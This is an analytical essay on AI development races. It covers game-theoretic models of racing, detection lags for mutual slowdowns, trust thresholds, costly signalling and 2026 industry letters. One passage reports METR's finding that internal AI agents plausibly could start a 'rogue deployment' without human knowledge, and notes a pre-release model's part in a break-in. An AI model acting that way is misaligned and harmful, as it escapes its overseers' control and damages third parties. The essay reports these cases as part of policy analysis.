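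The later history of the same race makes this doubtful. The United States kept building the missiles after learning that it was far ahead, and had more than 1,000 of them by 1965. Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to develop one. Yet the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a note. A project started out of fear of a rival may continue for other reasons once the fear has gone.

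The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 fits the model better. It showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the American government gave new priority to its own delayed satellite, which it launched four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these few cases as illustrations, and in each one many things other than information were changing.

### Laggards that can still win

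A race with a clear leader can still be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe analysed states that can either use a new technology at once or wait until they know how to make it less risky. A laggard waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile to the leader. A laggard that is fairly capable and very hostile uses the technology at once, because this gives it a chance of winning that it would not otherwise have. If it then catches up, the danger to both sides falls.

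This differs from the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where a tie is the most dangerous position when capabilities are public. In that model, states choose their precautions once, so a state that is level with its rival can improve its chances of winning only by taking fewer. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, waiting makes the technology safer, and a state that has drawn level has a reasonable chance of winning with a version it understands. News that a rival is a little behind could therefore be reassuring or alarming. For AI developers, this depends partly on whether a few more months of safety research would make the next model much safer, which would give a developer that has caught up a reason to wait.

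### An experiment with online players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an idealised AI race. They recruited players through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each player played a company racing against one other player.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

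Winners could also suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of a player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, each player earned 59 units if both always chose Safe. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 units in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version.

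In the two riskier versions, both players did far better if they both chose Safe, but each had a strong incentive to cheat. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win, and over nine rounds it carried only a 10% chance of a setback even in the 90% version. Making that one choice raised a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. The players could see each other's progress throughout. In the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this was a fully decisive race with public information.

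Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected fewer Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, the share of Unsafe choices was 56.4% at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

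The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results, and 64.0% of choices in it were Unsafe. In a simple comparison, this was significantly higher than in the other two versions. But they collected these data later, and 69% of the players in this version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, sex, age and appetite for risk.

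The findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not specified in advance. Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just done so (coefficient 0.607), enough to raise an even chance to about 65%. This estimate is for players who had just chosen Safe themselves and whose position in the race was average. In another analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start, the coefficient was 0.282 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of what looks like retaliation may therefore be a difference between pairs.

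The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates instead link a larger lead to slightly more Unsafe play, so players who had pulled ahead by taking risks seem to have kept taking them.

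To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population in which successful strategies spread. Its members always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with one of the two and then copy the rival's last move. When success strongly affects which strategies spread, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60% the best strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy, and at 90% it is to start Safe and then copy. The version of the model that best fits the players' behaviour includes a lot of random choice, so it only modestly supports the idea that people reasoned this way.

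Experiments with online players can show that people with no special liking for risk will take risks when the rules of a race reward it, but not how often companies would. These players had a few pounds at stake and two minutes for each decision, and they answered to no board, investors or regulator. A setback hurt only the winner who suffered it, so the experiment included nothing like a disaster that harms everyone. It also could not show whether disclosure is dangerous, because every pair could see who was ahead. A direct test would hide the rival's progress from a random half of the pairs and compare how often each group chose Unsafe.

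### Secrets that do not stay secret

The models treat secrecy as either present or absent, but players in a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising had to make an effort to keep secrets. Two teams playing governments and two playing technology companies competed to develop advanced AI, and they could hide their research spending and policy decisions from one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

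Spying was common, and the theft of models or research secrets was among the events facilitators saw most often. Company teams tended to stress safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, and such close finishes are very dangerous in the models of public information.

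This is much weaker evidence than the experiment. The findings rest on the recollections of the three facilitators, who had written records for only 17 of the games. They also helped design the exercise, decided the outcomes of players' moves, and wrote the paper. Many players were working or training in AI development or governance, so they may have acted out a story they already believed. No one varied what the teams knew about each other.

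Still, the games suggest a problem with keeping capabilities private to avoid a close race. If spies can find out who is ahead, secrecy favors the developer or government with the best spies and leaves the others with the fears that come with private information. The others may also cut precautions because they overestimate a rival, as the United States overestimated the Soviet Union.

### Which facts are safer to disclose

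The safest things to share are facts that help others be careful and reveal little about who is ahead. A developer can explain how a safeguard failed, how to test for a dangerous ability, or how thieves gained access to a model without saying how good its next model is. But incident reports need some editing because they can reveal that a developer has a stronger unreleased model, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in did.

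Even knowledge that only makes a technology safer can increase the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues found that if rivals are holding back from the riskiest technology, making it somewhat safer may persuade them to use it, which can cancel or outweigh the benefit. For example, a filter that stopped most attempts to misuse a dangerous model might lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have kept internal. This is a reason to state plainly how much risk remains with a new safeguard. It is a poor reason to keep the safeguard secret from developers that have already released such models, because there the safeguard reduces the danger.

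Evidence of the precautions a developer actually takes is also fairly safe to disclose, because in an assurance game it makes rivals more willing to be careful. News of a broken promise could make them less willing, if developers respond to each other as the online players seem to have done. But hiding violations would make an agreement worthless, and how soon they have to be revealed depends on how much a developer can gain in the meantime.

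A developer's exact position in the race is riskier to reveal. The models suggest publishing it when the gap is large and keeping it private when the gap is small and even a small lead is decisive. Developers could not follow that rule for long, because rivals would soon take silence to mean that the race was close. A leader would also be tempted to exaggerate its lead to discourage the others, as Khrushchev did. Any rule would have to settle beforehand what each developer reports, whatever the figures are, and someone would have to check the figures.

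As a compromise, developers could send detailed figures to a neutral body, which would announce only that some developer had reached a level of capability that called for stronger safeguards. Everyone would learn when to take more care without learning how the developers ranked. With so few developers, rivals might guess which one it was, but they still would not know how far ahead it was.

Planned release dates, recent breakthroughs and the methods behind them are the most dangerous information to share. A developer that is behind can use them to work out how much time it has and what it would need to do to catch up. Competition law also restricts some exchanges of this kind.

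Training curves fall somewhere in between. Rankings already cover released models, so the curves would add information about unreleased ones. Without an agreement, that information could reassure developers if it revealed large gaps between them, or make them hurry if it revealed small ones. But neither formal model of information includes agreements, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Developers that had agreed to limit the pace of their progress would need something like these curves to check whether the others were complying. That favours settling the terms of a slowdown first and publishing the curves as part of it.

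## How fast a mutual slowdown must be checked, and how much trust it needs

When two developers agree to slow down, either can gain by secretly speeding up until the other finds out. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) calculate how soon the other must find out for the agreement to hold. Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, they studied developers that can only stop permanently and may suspect each other of being unwilling to stop at all.

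### When pacing is stable

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a slowdown, two developers choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). One unit of time is how long a racing developer needs to gain one unit of capability. Safety research and institutions' preparations advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and set a threshold, the highest capability that is safe at that moment. Two developers on the threshold can pace, developing at speed g, without risking a disaster. If either goes above it, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard, h, is the rate at which a disaster arrives. At a hazard of 0.8, the chance of one within a tenth of a unit of time is about 8%. In the paper, the hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold, but the calculations here keep it constant.

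A developer's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's:

profit = exp(a × own capability − b × rival's capability)

Here a is larger than b, so both developers' profits grow when their capabilities rise equally. With a = 2 and b = 1, one more unit of capability multiplies a developer's profit by about 7.4 if the rival makes no progress and by about 2.7 if the rival gains one unit too.

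The developers' profits grow at a rate of a − b if both race and g(a − b) if both pace. Pacing therefore lowers their growth by (1 − g)(a − b) but avoids the hazard h. When h is smaller than that reduction, permanent pacing is not stable, because either developer can guarantee itself at least what a race would give it by racing, whatever the other does.

Racing is stable only if h is no larger than a higher cut-off, (1 − g)a. Suppose a developer is slightly ahead, with its model exactly on the threshold, and its rival races regardless. If the leader paces until the rival catches up, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)a but avoids the hazard in the meantime. When h is larger than (1 − g)a, the leader does better by pacing for a while than by always racing, even though its rival never slows down.

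| Hazard | Stable outcomes | With a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(a − b)** | Racing only | h below 0.5 |
| **Between the cut-offs** | Racing and pacing | h from 0.5 to 1 |
| **Above (1 − g)a** | Pacing only | h above 1 |

Between the cut-offs, the developers are in an assurance game. In one of the paper's examples, a developer that is slightly ahead can pace until its rival catches up and then race again. Against a rival that always races, this is worth 0.3396 for each unit of the leader's current profit, while racing at once is worth 0.3448. This small difference is enough to keep both developers racing. If the rival would also pace after catching up, the leader would do better to slow down, so the pacing equilibrium requires the leader to give up its lead.

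Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patient developers all favour pacing. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing developer does.

An agreement to pause also has to come early enough. If two tied developers pause when they are already above the threshold, safety will eventually catch up, but until then their profits stay flat and the hazard continues, because the dangerous models still exist. With a hazard of 0.8 and future profits discounted at a rate of 3, pausing is better than racing under the paper's formulas only if safety would catch up within about 0.1 units of time. Once the developers have raced for about 0.1 units of time beyond the threshold, safety would take longer than that to catch up, so they keep racing, even under the paper's pacing strategy.

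### How long cheating can stay hidden

So far each developer could see what the other was doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a developer keeps a new model internal for a fixed time, L, before releasing it, and that the model brings neither profit nor danger until its release. Rivals learn of the model only when it is released, so L is the detection lag.

Suppose both developers have promised to pace, and each will race forever once it sees that the other has broken the promise. Take a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.8. If both keep the promise, their profits grow at 0.5, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of current profit.

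A cheater starts racing in secret. After a time L its first improved model comes out and the rival notices, but the rival's own faster models take another L to reach the market. During that second period the cheater's capability pushes its profits up at a rate of 2, while the rival's slower progress pulls them down at 0.5. With the discount rate and the hazard, the expected value of its profits shrinks at

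3 + 0.8 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.3

Once the rival's faster models arrive, they pull the cheater's profits down at 1 instead of 0.5, and the rate becomes 2.8. Counting from the release of the first improved model, and writing x for exp(−2.3L), cheating is worth

(1 − x)/2.3 + x/2.8

If the rival noticed and responded at once, this would be 1/2.8, or about 0.36, which is less than the 0.4 from pacing. If the rival never noticed, it would be 1/2.3, or about 0.43. The two sides are equal at x = 0.448, which gives a lag of about 0.35, so pacing holds if the lag is no longer than that.

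In 0.35 units of time, the cheater gains a lead of about 0.17 units of capability. The rival cannot close this gap by racing, since both then move at full speed. As long as no disaster happens, the lead keeps the cheater's profits about 19% higher than in a race from equal positions.

The permitted lag depends heavily on the hazard:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | None |
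| **0.6** | 0.09 |
| **0.7** | 0.20 |
| **0.8** | 0.35 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 |
| **1 or more** | Any |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a developer whose rival is pacing would not want to race even if the rival never found out. Fast detection matters most when the danger is great enough to make a slowdown worthwhile but not great enough by itself to stop each developer from cheating.

Racing remains an equilibrium however short the detection lag is. A developer that is level with a racing rival would only fall behind by slowing down, without reducing the danger, because the more capable model sets the hazard. This is true even when the hazard is above 1. The earlier result that only pacing is stable in that case relies on a stricter test, in which a strategy has to make sense in every position, including one where a developer is already ahead. With hidden models, Fudenberg and Koh test only whether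 either developer could gain by changing its plan at the start. Detection can therefore keep a slowdown going, but developers that expect each other to race will do so even under perfect surveillance, so they also need a way to start pacing together.

The limit of 0.35 is hard to convert into months. If a racing developer needed a year to gain a unit of capability, the limit would be about four months, but that assumes a discount rate of 3, at which a dollar due in a year is worth five cents today. At a rate of 1.1, the dollar is worth 33 cents and the limit rises to about 15 months, because a patient developer cares more about the race that its cheating would start. Fudenberg and Koh exclude rates of 1 or less with these values, since an endless race without a disaster would then be infinitely valuable. Most companies are more patient than either rate implies, although their leaders may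 not be if they expect the race to end within a few years.

If AI systems made research twice as fast, a racing developer would gain the same capability in half the time, so the permitted lag would halve.

### How long developers have kept models hidden

Public evidence on how long developers keep models hidden comes mostly from a few cases. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its model o1 secret for ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get*, an article by the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public information, notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, also about seven months before the launch. Some outsiders could therefore have learned about the model long before rivals could test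 it.

The lags of seven to ten months fall between the example's limits of four and 15 months, so these cases do not show whether a slowdown could last if the only check were what rivals see when a model is released. The Redwood Research author thinks that developers now release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluation, largely because of competition. If so, ordinary lags may be shorter than they were for GPT-4 and o1. But a slowdown would weaken that competition, so the lags might grow again during the period when they matter most.

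Both cases also come from a time when OpenAI had no agreement to evade. In the model, a developer can't choose L, and it gains nothing from an AI model until release. A real cheater could hold an AI model back for longer and gain a lead without releasing anything, by using it to write code and run experiments for the next one.

Internal models can also be dangerous. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do and how risky they are, describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's staff had access to the four developers' most capable internal models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). They concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without any human knowing.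 The pre-release OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in did harm before any rival could test it.

This has opposing effects on Fudenberg and Koh's result. A cheater whose hidden model can cause a disaster bears that risk before it earns anything from the model, which makes cheating less attractive. But the other developers don't know they bear the same risk, so they can't respond. And a developer that trusts its internal controls may ignore the risk altogether.

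Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators with continuing access to a developer could shorten or remove the lag by reporting internal progress before release. Checks on computing hardware and training could also help, without anyone examining the model itself. In the example, reducing the lag from seven months to one would make pacing stable for an impatient developer with a limit of four months, but would make no difference to a patient one with a limit of 15.

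### When stopping is final

Developers in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* have to detect cheating, while those in *Racing to Ruin* have to detect that a rival has kept its word. In *Racing to Ruin*, both developers begin by racing, and one that stops can never start again. The danger comes from developing new technology, so it ends once both have stopped. Each developer learns of the other's stop after a random delay. Until then, it can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news has not yet arrived.

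Suppose the hazard is higher than *a*, so each developer wants to stop if the other does. If both could see each other perfectly and knew this about each other, they would both stop immediately, because each would know that if it stopped first, its rival would see this and have no reason to continue.

With a delay, the developer that stops first falls behind while its rival races on, and the danger continues as well. Fudenberg and Koh show that both racing forever is an equilibrium when news arrives at a rate below

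ra / (h − a + b)

where r is the discount rate. The average delay is one divided by the rate of news. In their main example r is 0.1, h is 1, a is 0.5 and b is 0.25, so the cut-off is 1/15 and the average delay would have to be longer than 15 units of time. That is a very mild requirement, because in a race at this hazard a disaster arrives after one unit on average.

When news is faster than that, the developers eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, because the second to stop earns extra profit until it hears that the first has stopped. The result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out for a while hoping the other will stop first. Faster news reduces both the extra profit and the time they are willing to hold out. When news is already fast, halving the average delay roughly halves the paper's upper limit on how far the technology can overshoot.

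### Three levels of trust

The analysis so far assumes that each developer knows the other would stop in the right circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh then add a type that never stops, which they call "crazy". A developer could refuse to stop without being irrational, for instance because it did not believe in the danger, so we call this type "determined" instead. We call a developer "responsive" if it will stop when its rival does, and write p for the probability that the rival is responsive.

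With an average delay of two units and the other values as before, the possible courses of events have these values, in multiples of a developer's current profit per unit of time:

| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| **Both stop now** | 10 |
| **The rival stops now, and the developer stops when it hears** | 5.45 |
| **The developer stops now, and the rival stops when it hears** | 3.24 |
| **Both race forever** | 1.18 |
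| **The developer stops now, and the rival never does** | 0.74 |

To coordinate, responsive developers can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow. These two approaches need different amounts of trust.

On an agreed date, the temptation is to keep going until news arrives that the rival has really stopped. Against a responsive rival, this brings 5.45 where stopping on time brings 10. Against a determined one, it brings 1.18 where stopping brings 0.74. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust in odds, p/(1 − p), and stopping on the agreed date is worthwhile when the odds are at least

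(1.18 − 0.74) / (10 − 5.45)

This is about 0.10, or a probability of 9%. A developer that stops first is comparing its gamble with racing forever. If the rival is responsive it gets 3.24 instead of 1.18, and if the rival is determined it gets 0.74 instead of 1.18. The odds must then be at least

(1.18 − 0.74) / (3.24 − 1.18)

or about 0.21, a probability of 17%.

These cut-offs divide trust into three zones. Below 9%, both developers race forever in every equilibrium, and a disaster is certain. Between 9% and 17%, responsive developers stop at once in one equilibrium and nobody ever stops in another, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other. Above 17%, stopping at once is still an equilibrium and racing forever becomes unlikely. The chance that two responsive developers never stop is at most the square of the higher cut-off divided by the actual odds. The higher cut-off is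 about 0.21 when written as odds, so at even odds this limit is 0.21 squared, or about 4%.

These figures are low compared with the 2/3 needed in the assurance game at the start, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing together. Developers need more trust if the danger is smaller and future profits count for less. With r at 0.4 and h at 0.6, the same formulas require a probability of at least 31% even when news is instant. Below that, every equilibrium ends in ruin, and monitoring can help only if it also changes what developers believe about each other's willingness to stop.

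### Why faster news can do harm

If developers learn sooner that a rival has stopped, the one that stops first loses less, because the other follows sooner. But faster news also makes it less risky to break an agreed date and wait for proof that the rival has stopped, because there is less time for a disaster to happen during the wait. If the news comes quickly enough, a developer might as well wait for it. When both developers do this, neither stops, so neither gets the proof it is waiting for.

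In the paper's main example, the two kinds of coordination therefore need these minimum probabilities that the rival is responsive:

| Average delay | Agreed date | Stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| **2** | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| **1** | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| **0.5** | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Two developers that each put the chance at 8.3% (odds of 0.09) can stop on an agreed date when the average delay is four units. When the delay falls below about 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for proof, so the agreement fails and every equilibrium ends in ruin. Below about 0.56 units, news arrives quickly enough that stopping first is worth the risk, and they can coordinate again.

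Improving a monitoring system from poor to fair could therefore do harm if trust is low, even though making it very good would help. In this example, the harm occurs only when the probability is between about 7% and 12%. With r at 0.4 and h at 0.6, the range is about 62% to 75%, which is closer to the confidence rival developers might actually have. With more trust than that, faster news moves them directly into the zone where stopping first works.

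The reversal also depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. If a developer could restart, it would lose less by stopping on time and checking afterwards, because it could resume if its rival had not stopped. Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could lead developers to stop earlier, though such threats could also prolong the race. Real pauses are easier to reverse than those in the model, so moderately fast news is less likely to do harm.

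### Being found out in a longer race

In both models, a race is the only penalty for failing to hold back. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a different penalty, where unsafe developers lose their income for any round in which others find them out. The race resembles the one in the experiment with online players, in that unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The final prize is 10,000, and developers also compete for an income of 4 in every round. Careful developers pay 1 per round for safety. Over time, developers copy the strategies that do best.

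Detection makes little difference if the prize is close. With 100 rounds to go, the prize is worth 100 per round, so occasionally losing an income of at most 4 does not deter anyone. Instead, the outcome depends on speed, s, and on the chance that a developer that is always unsafe suffers a setback. Everyone is better off being careful if that chance is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% when s = 1.5. But careful behaviour spreads only if the chance is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% for the same s. Between these two thresholds, developers settle on unsafe behaviour that leaves them all worse off.

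If the prize is a million rounds away, it is worth only 0.01 per round, and detection becomes decisive. Comparing developers that are always careful with developers that never are, Han and colleagues' payoffs give careful behaviour the advantage when the chance of a setback is above these levels:

| Chance of being found out in a round | Chance of a setback above which careful behaviour wins |
|---|---|
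| **0%** | 64% |
| **20%** | 46% |
| **40%** | 18% |
| **50%** | 0% |

Han and colleagues also tried a harsher rule, under which a developer caught cheating loses its income in all later rounds too. This works as well as certain detection when the prize is distant, but changes nothing when the prize is close, because the offender can still win it. The cheater in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* likewise keeps its lead after the rival finds out. Developers that expect a decisive breakthrough soon would therefore need penalties that take away the lead. A fine or the loss of some customers would be enough only if they expected many more years of ordinary competition.

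In this model, when setbacks are rare and the prize is distant, developers earn more on average by being fast and unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would then improve "social welfare", though they count only the developers' own payoffs. Their results hold up when setbacks hurt other developers in the race, but their calculation leaves out disasters that hurt people outside the race.

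### What changes when developers differ

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume two identical developers. If the two disagree about the danger, the checks have to be fast enough for the less worried one. In the slowdown example, if one developer puts the hazard at 0.8 and the other at 0.6, the longest acceptable lag is 0.09 instead of 0.35. If one of them puts it below 0.5, no checks are fast enough, because that developer prefers a race to a slowdown that everyone keeps. Agreement about the danger may therefore help a slowdown more than better monitoring would.

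It also matters whether the danger ends when development does. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, a technology remains dangerous after both developers have stopped improving it. Each developer faces the existing danger whether or not it stops, so it compares only the growth in its profits with the increase in the danger. A severe but constant danger cannot stop such a race, and a higher constant danger prolongs it, because developers have less future profit to protect. A developer that thinks its existing models have already created most of the risk might reason this way.

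The speed of safety progress, g, is fixed in the slowdown model, but developers can influence it. In the worked example, lowering g from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the longest acceptable lag from 0.35 to 0.15, while raising it to 0.6 makes pacing stable at any lag. A slowdown could therefore become easier to sustain over time if it allowed developers to move staff from building models to making them safe. But if safety researchers need ever more capable models to study, g would fall during a slowdown, and safety might never catch up during a full pause.

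There are also more than two developers. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for the case of perfect observation extends to any number, because developers stop one by one until the last has no reason to continue. That sequence would end at the first developer determined to keep racing. In Han and colleagues' model with a close prize, adding developers widens the range of risks in which they behave unsafely to their own detriment, because one unsafe developer is enough to win the race.

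Outsiders could also overtake two leading developers that slowed down together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. If the leaders slowed to half speed and the open-weight developers kept going at full speed, the open-weight developers would catch up in eight months. An agreement between the leaders would then no longer control the hazard, however well they monitored each other.

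Differences in how many competitors developers have can also reduce unsafe behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated Han and colleagues' race on networks in which each developer competes only with its neighbours. Unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers had very many neighbours and most had few, but the results hardly changed when all had the same number. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence everyone by concentrating on a well-connected minority. But these simulations had at least 100 players, while the leading AI developers are a handful of companies that nearly all compete with one another. Their network is probably more like the one in which everyone is connected, where the structure made no difference.

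Detection in Fudenberg and Koh's models is slow but never wrong, whereas a real developer might mistake a rival's new data centre or an unusually good model for a breach. If any apparent breach starts a permanent race, one false alarm ends the agreement. Quick checks on thin evidence will produce more false alarms than slower checks. Developers could limit the damage by racing only until they had cancelled out the suspected lead, but a cheater would then have less to fear, and the others would have to detect cheating sooner.

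## How a developer can show that it will keep to safety measures

Checks can catch a developer that breaks an agreement, but its rivals have to decide whether to trust it before they make one. A sincere developer wants to be careful as long as its rival is, but an exploiter wants to race ahead while its rival is careful. Both would promise caution, so rivals cannot tell them apart by their promises. To show that it is sincere, a developer has to do something that an exploiter would not find worthwhile, which economists call a costly signal.

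### When an act reveals intentions

Michael Spence worked out the condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where workers know their own ability but employers do not. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able one 1. If employers require 1.5 units, an able worker spends 0.75 to raise their pay by 1. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so they don't get the education. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups, even if education teaches them nothing useful.

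Spence's workers all gain the same amount from being believed. Developers have a harder problem, because an exploiter gains more from trust than a sincere developer does. In the payoff tables at the start, mutual distrust leaves each developer with 2. Winning the rival's trust raises that to 4 for a sincere developer and to 5 for an exploiter, so trust is worth 2 to the first and 3 to the second. If an act costs both types the same, the cost determines who would pay it:

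| Cost of the act | Developers that would pay it to win trust |
|---|---|
| **Below 2** | Both types |
| **Between 2 and 3** | Exploiters only |
| **Above 3** | Neither |

A signal can show that a developer is sincere only if sending it lowers a sincere developer's payoff by at most 2 and an exploiter's by at least 3. A signal that lowers both payoffs by the same amount therefore cannot separate the two. If that amount is between 2 and 3, sending the signal is a reason for suspicion, because only an exploiter would still gain from it.

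A large donation to safety research would fail this test, because the donor loses the same amount whatever it intends. Giving up a lead is more promising, because a lead is worth most to a developer that plans to race with it. Suppose a long delay lets the rival catch up, lowering the value of mutual caution from 4 to 3 and the value of racing against a careful rival from 5 to 2. A sincere developer then loses 1 and an exploiter loses 3, which is just enough to pass the test.

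Weaker signals can still be useful. In the assurance game, a developer is careful if it is at least 2/3 sure that its rival will be careful too. If it starts out 1/2 sure, seeing its rival do something that sincere developers do twice as often as exploiters is enough to raise its confidence to 2/3.

### Tied hands, sunk costs and first steps

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they will defend an interest abroad. They can sink costs by spending money they won't get back whatever happens next, for instance on building up an army. Or they can tie their hands, for instance by making a public threat that would embarrass them at home if they backed down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

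Tied hands work well here because the penalty falls mainly on developers that break their commitments. Suppose a developer signs a contract that imposes a penalty of 3 if it races against a careful rival. A sincere developer never incurs the penalty, while an exploiter would lose everything it gained from being trusted. If the exploiter had only an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be 6 to cancel that gain on average.

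In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd studied how a state can prove that it is not aggressive. In his model, the state does this by making a concession that leaves it exposed. The concession has to be large enough that a greedy state would not make it, but not so large that a sincere state would not dare to. Kydd applied this to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return.

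The range of concessions that work can be narrow. In a contest with two stages, a developer that is careful in the first stage might earn its rival's trust in the second, while otherwise both race in the second. With the payoffs above and an even chance that the rival is careful in the first stage, a developer's care in that stage separates sincere developers from exploiters only if the stage carries between two thirds and four fifths of the total stakes. If it carried less, an exploiter would behave well at first and cheat in the second stage, and if it carried more, a sincere developer would refuse the risk. If the chance that the rival is careful at first falls below 2/7, no division of the stakes separates the two types. A first step therefore has to put a lot at risk, and the developer taking it needs some hope that its rival will be careful too.

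### How earlier model releases worked as signals

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They added installment costs and reducible costs to the existing categories of tied hands and sunk costs. Installment costs fall due over time, as when a developer commits to paying for outside tests every year. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can earn them back. For example, a developer that spends heavily on security may later win customers who value it. An exploiter might make the same investment just to win those customers.

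The main commercial example Imbrie and his colleagues gave was the release of chatbots. OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 and published a long account of its dangers when it released the model in March 2023. The researchers thought OpenAI's earlier launch of ChatGPT had drowned out this signal by leading other companies to rush out their own products. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor released something comparable, and the researchers counted the business it lost as an installment cost.

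Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper appeared. According to the New York Times, Altman complained to her that it criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. A few weeks later the board briefly removed him. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude, the paper's example of restraint as a signal, could not have reassured a rival at the time, because outsiders learned the reason for it mainly from Anthropic itself, after the event. CSET warned that signals can confuse some audiences, and that openness can conflict with privacy and security.

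### What the statements of 2026 revealed

Employees of the leading developers asked the American government, in a letter of 28 July 2026 titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to The Decoder. They did not call for a pause, and the letter did not commit their employers to anything.

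The developers therefore gave up very little by supporting the letter, and an exploiter could have supported it too. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* by Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger earlier called thezvi. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

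Signing may have been riskier for individual employees. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, has 1,134 signatures. Nearly a quarter of them (267) are anonymous, perhaps because the signers feared trouble at work. But the signatures are uncertain evidence even of the signers' own views. Danny Sawyer of Google commented that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, and that he had signed because a plan was better than panic.

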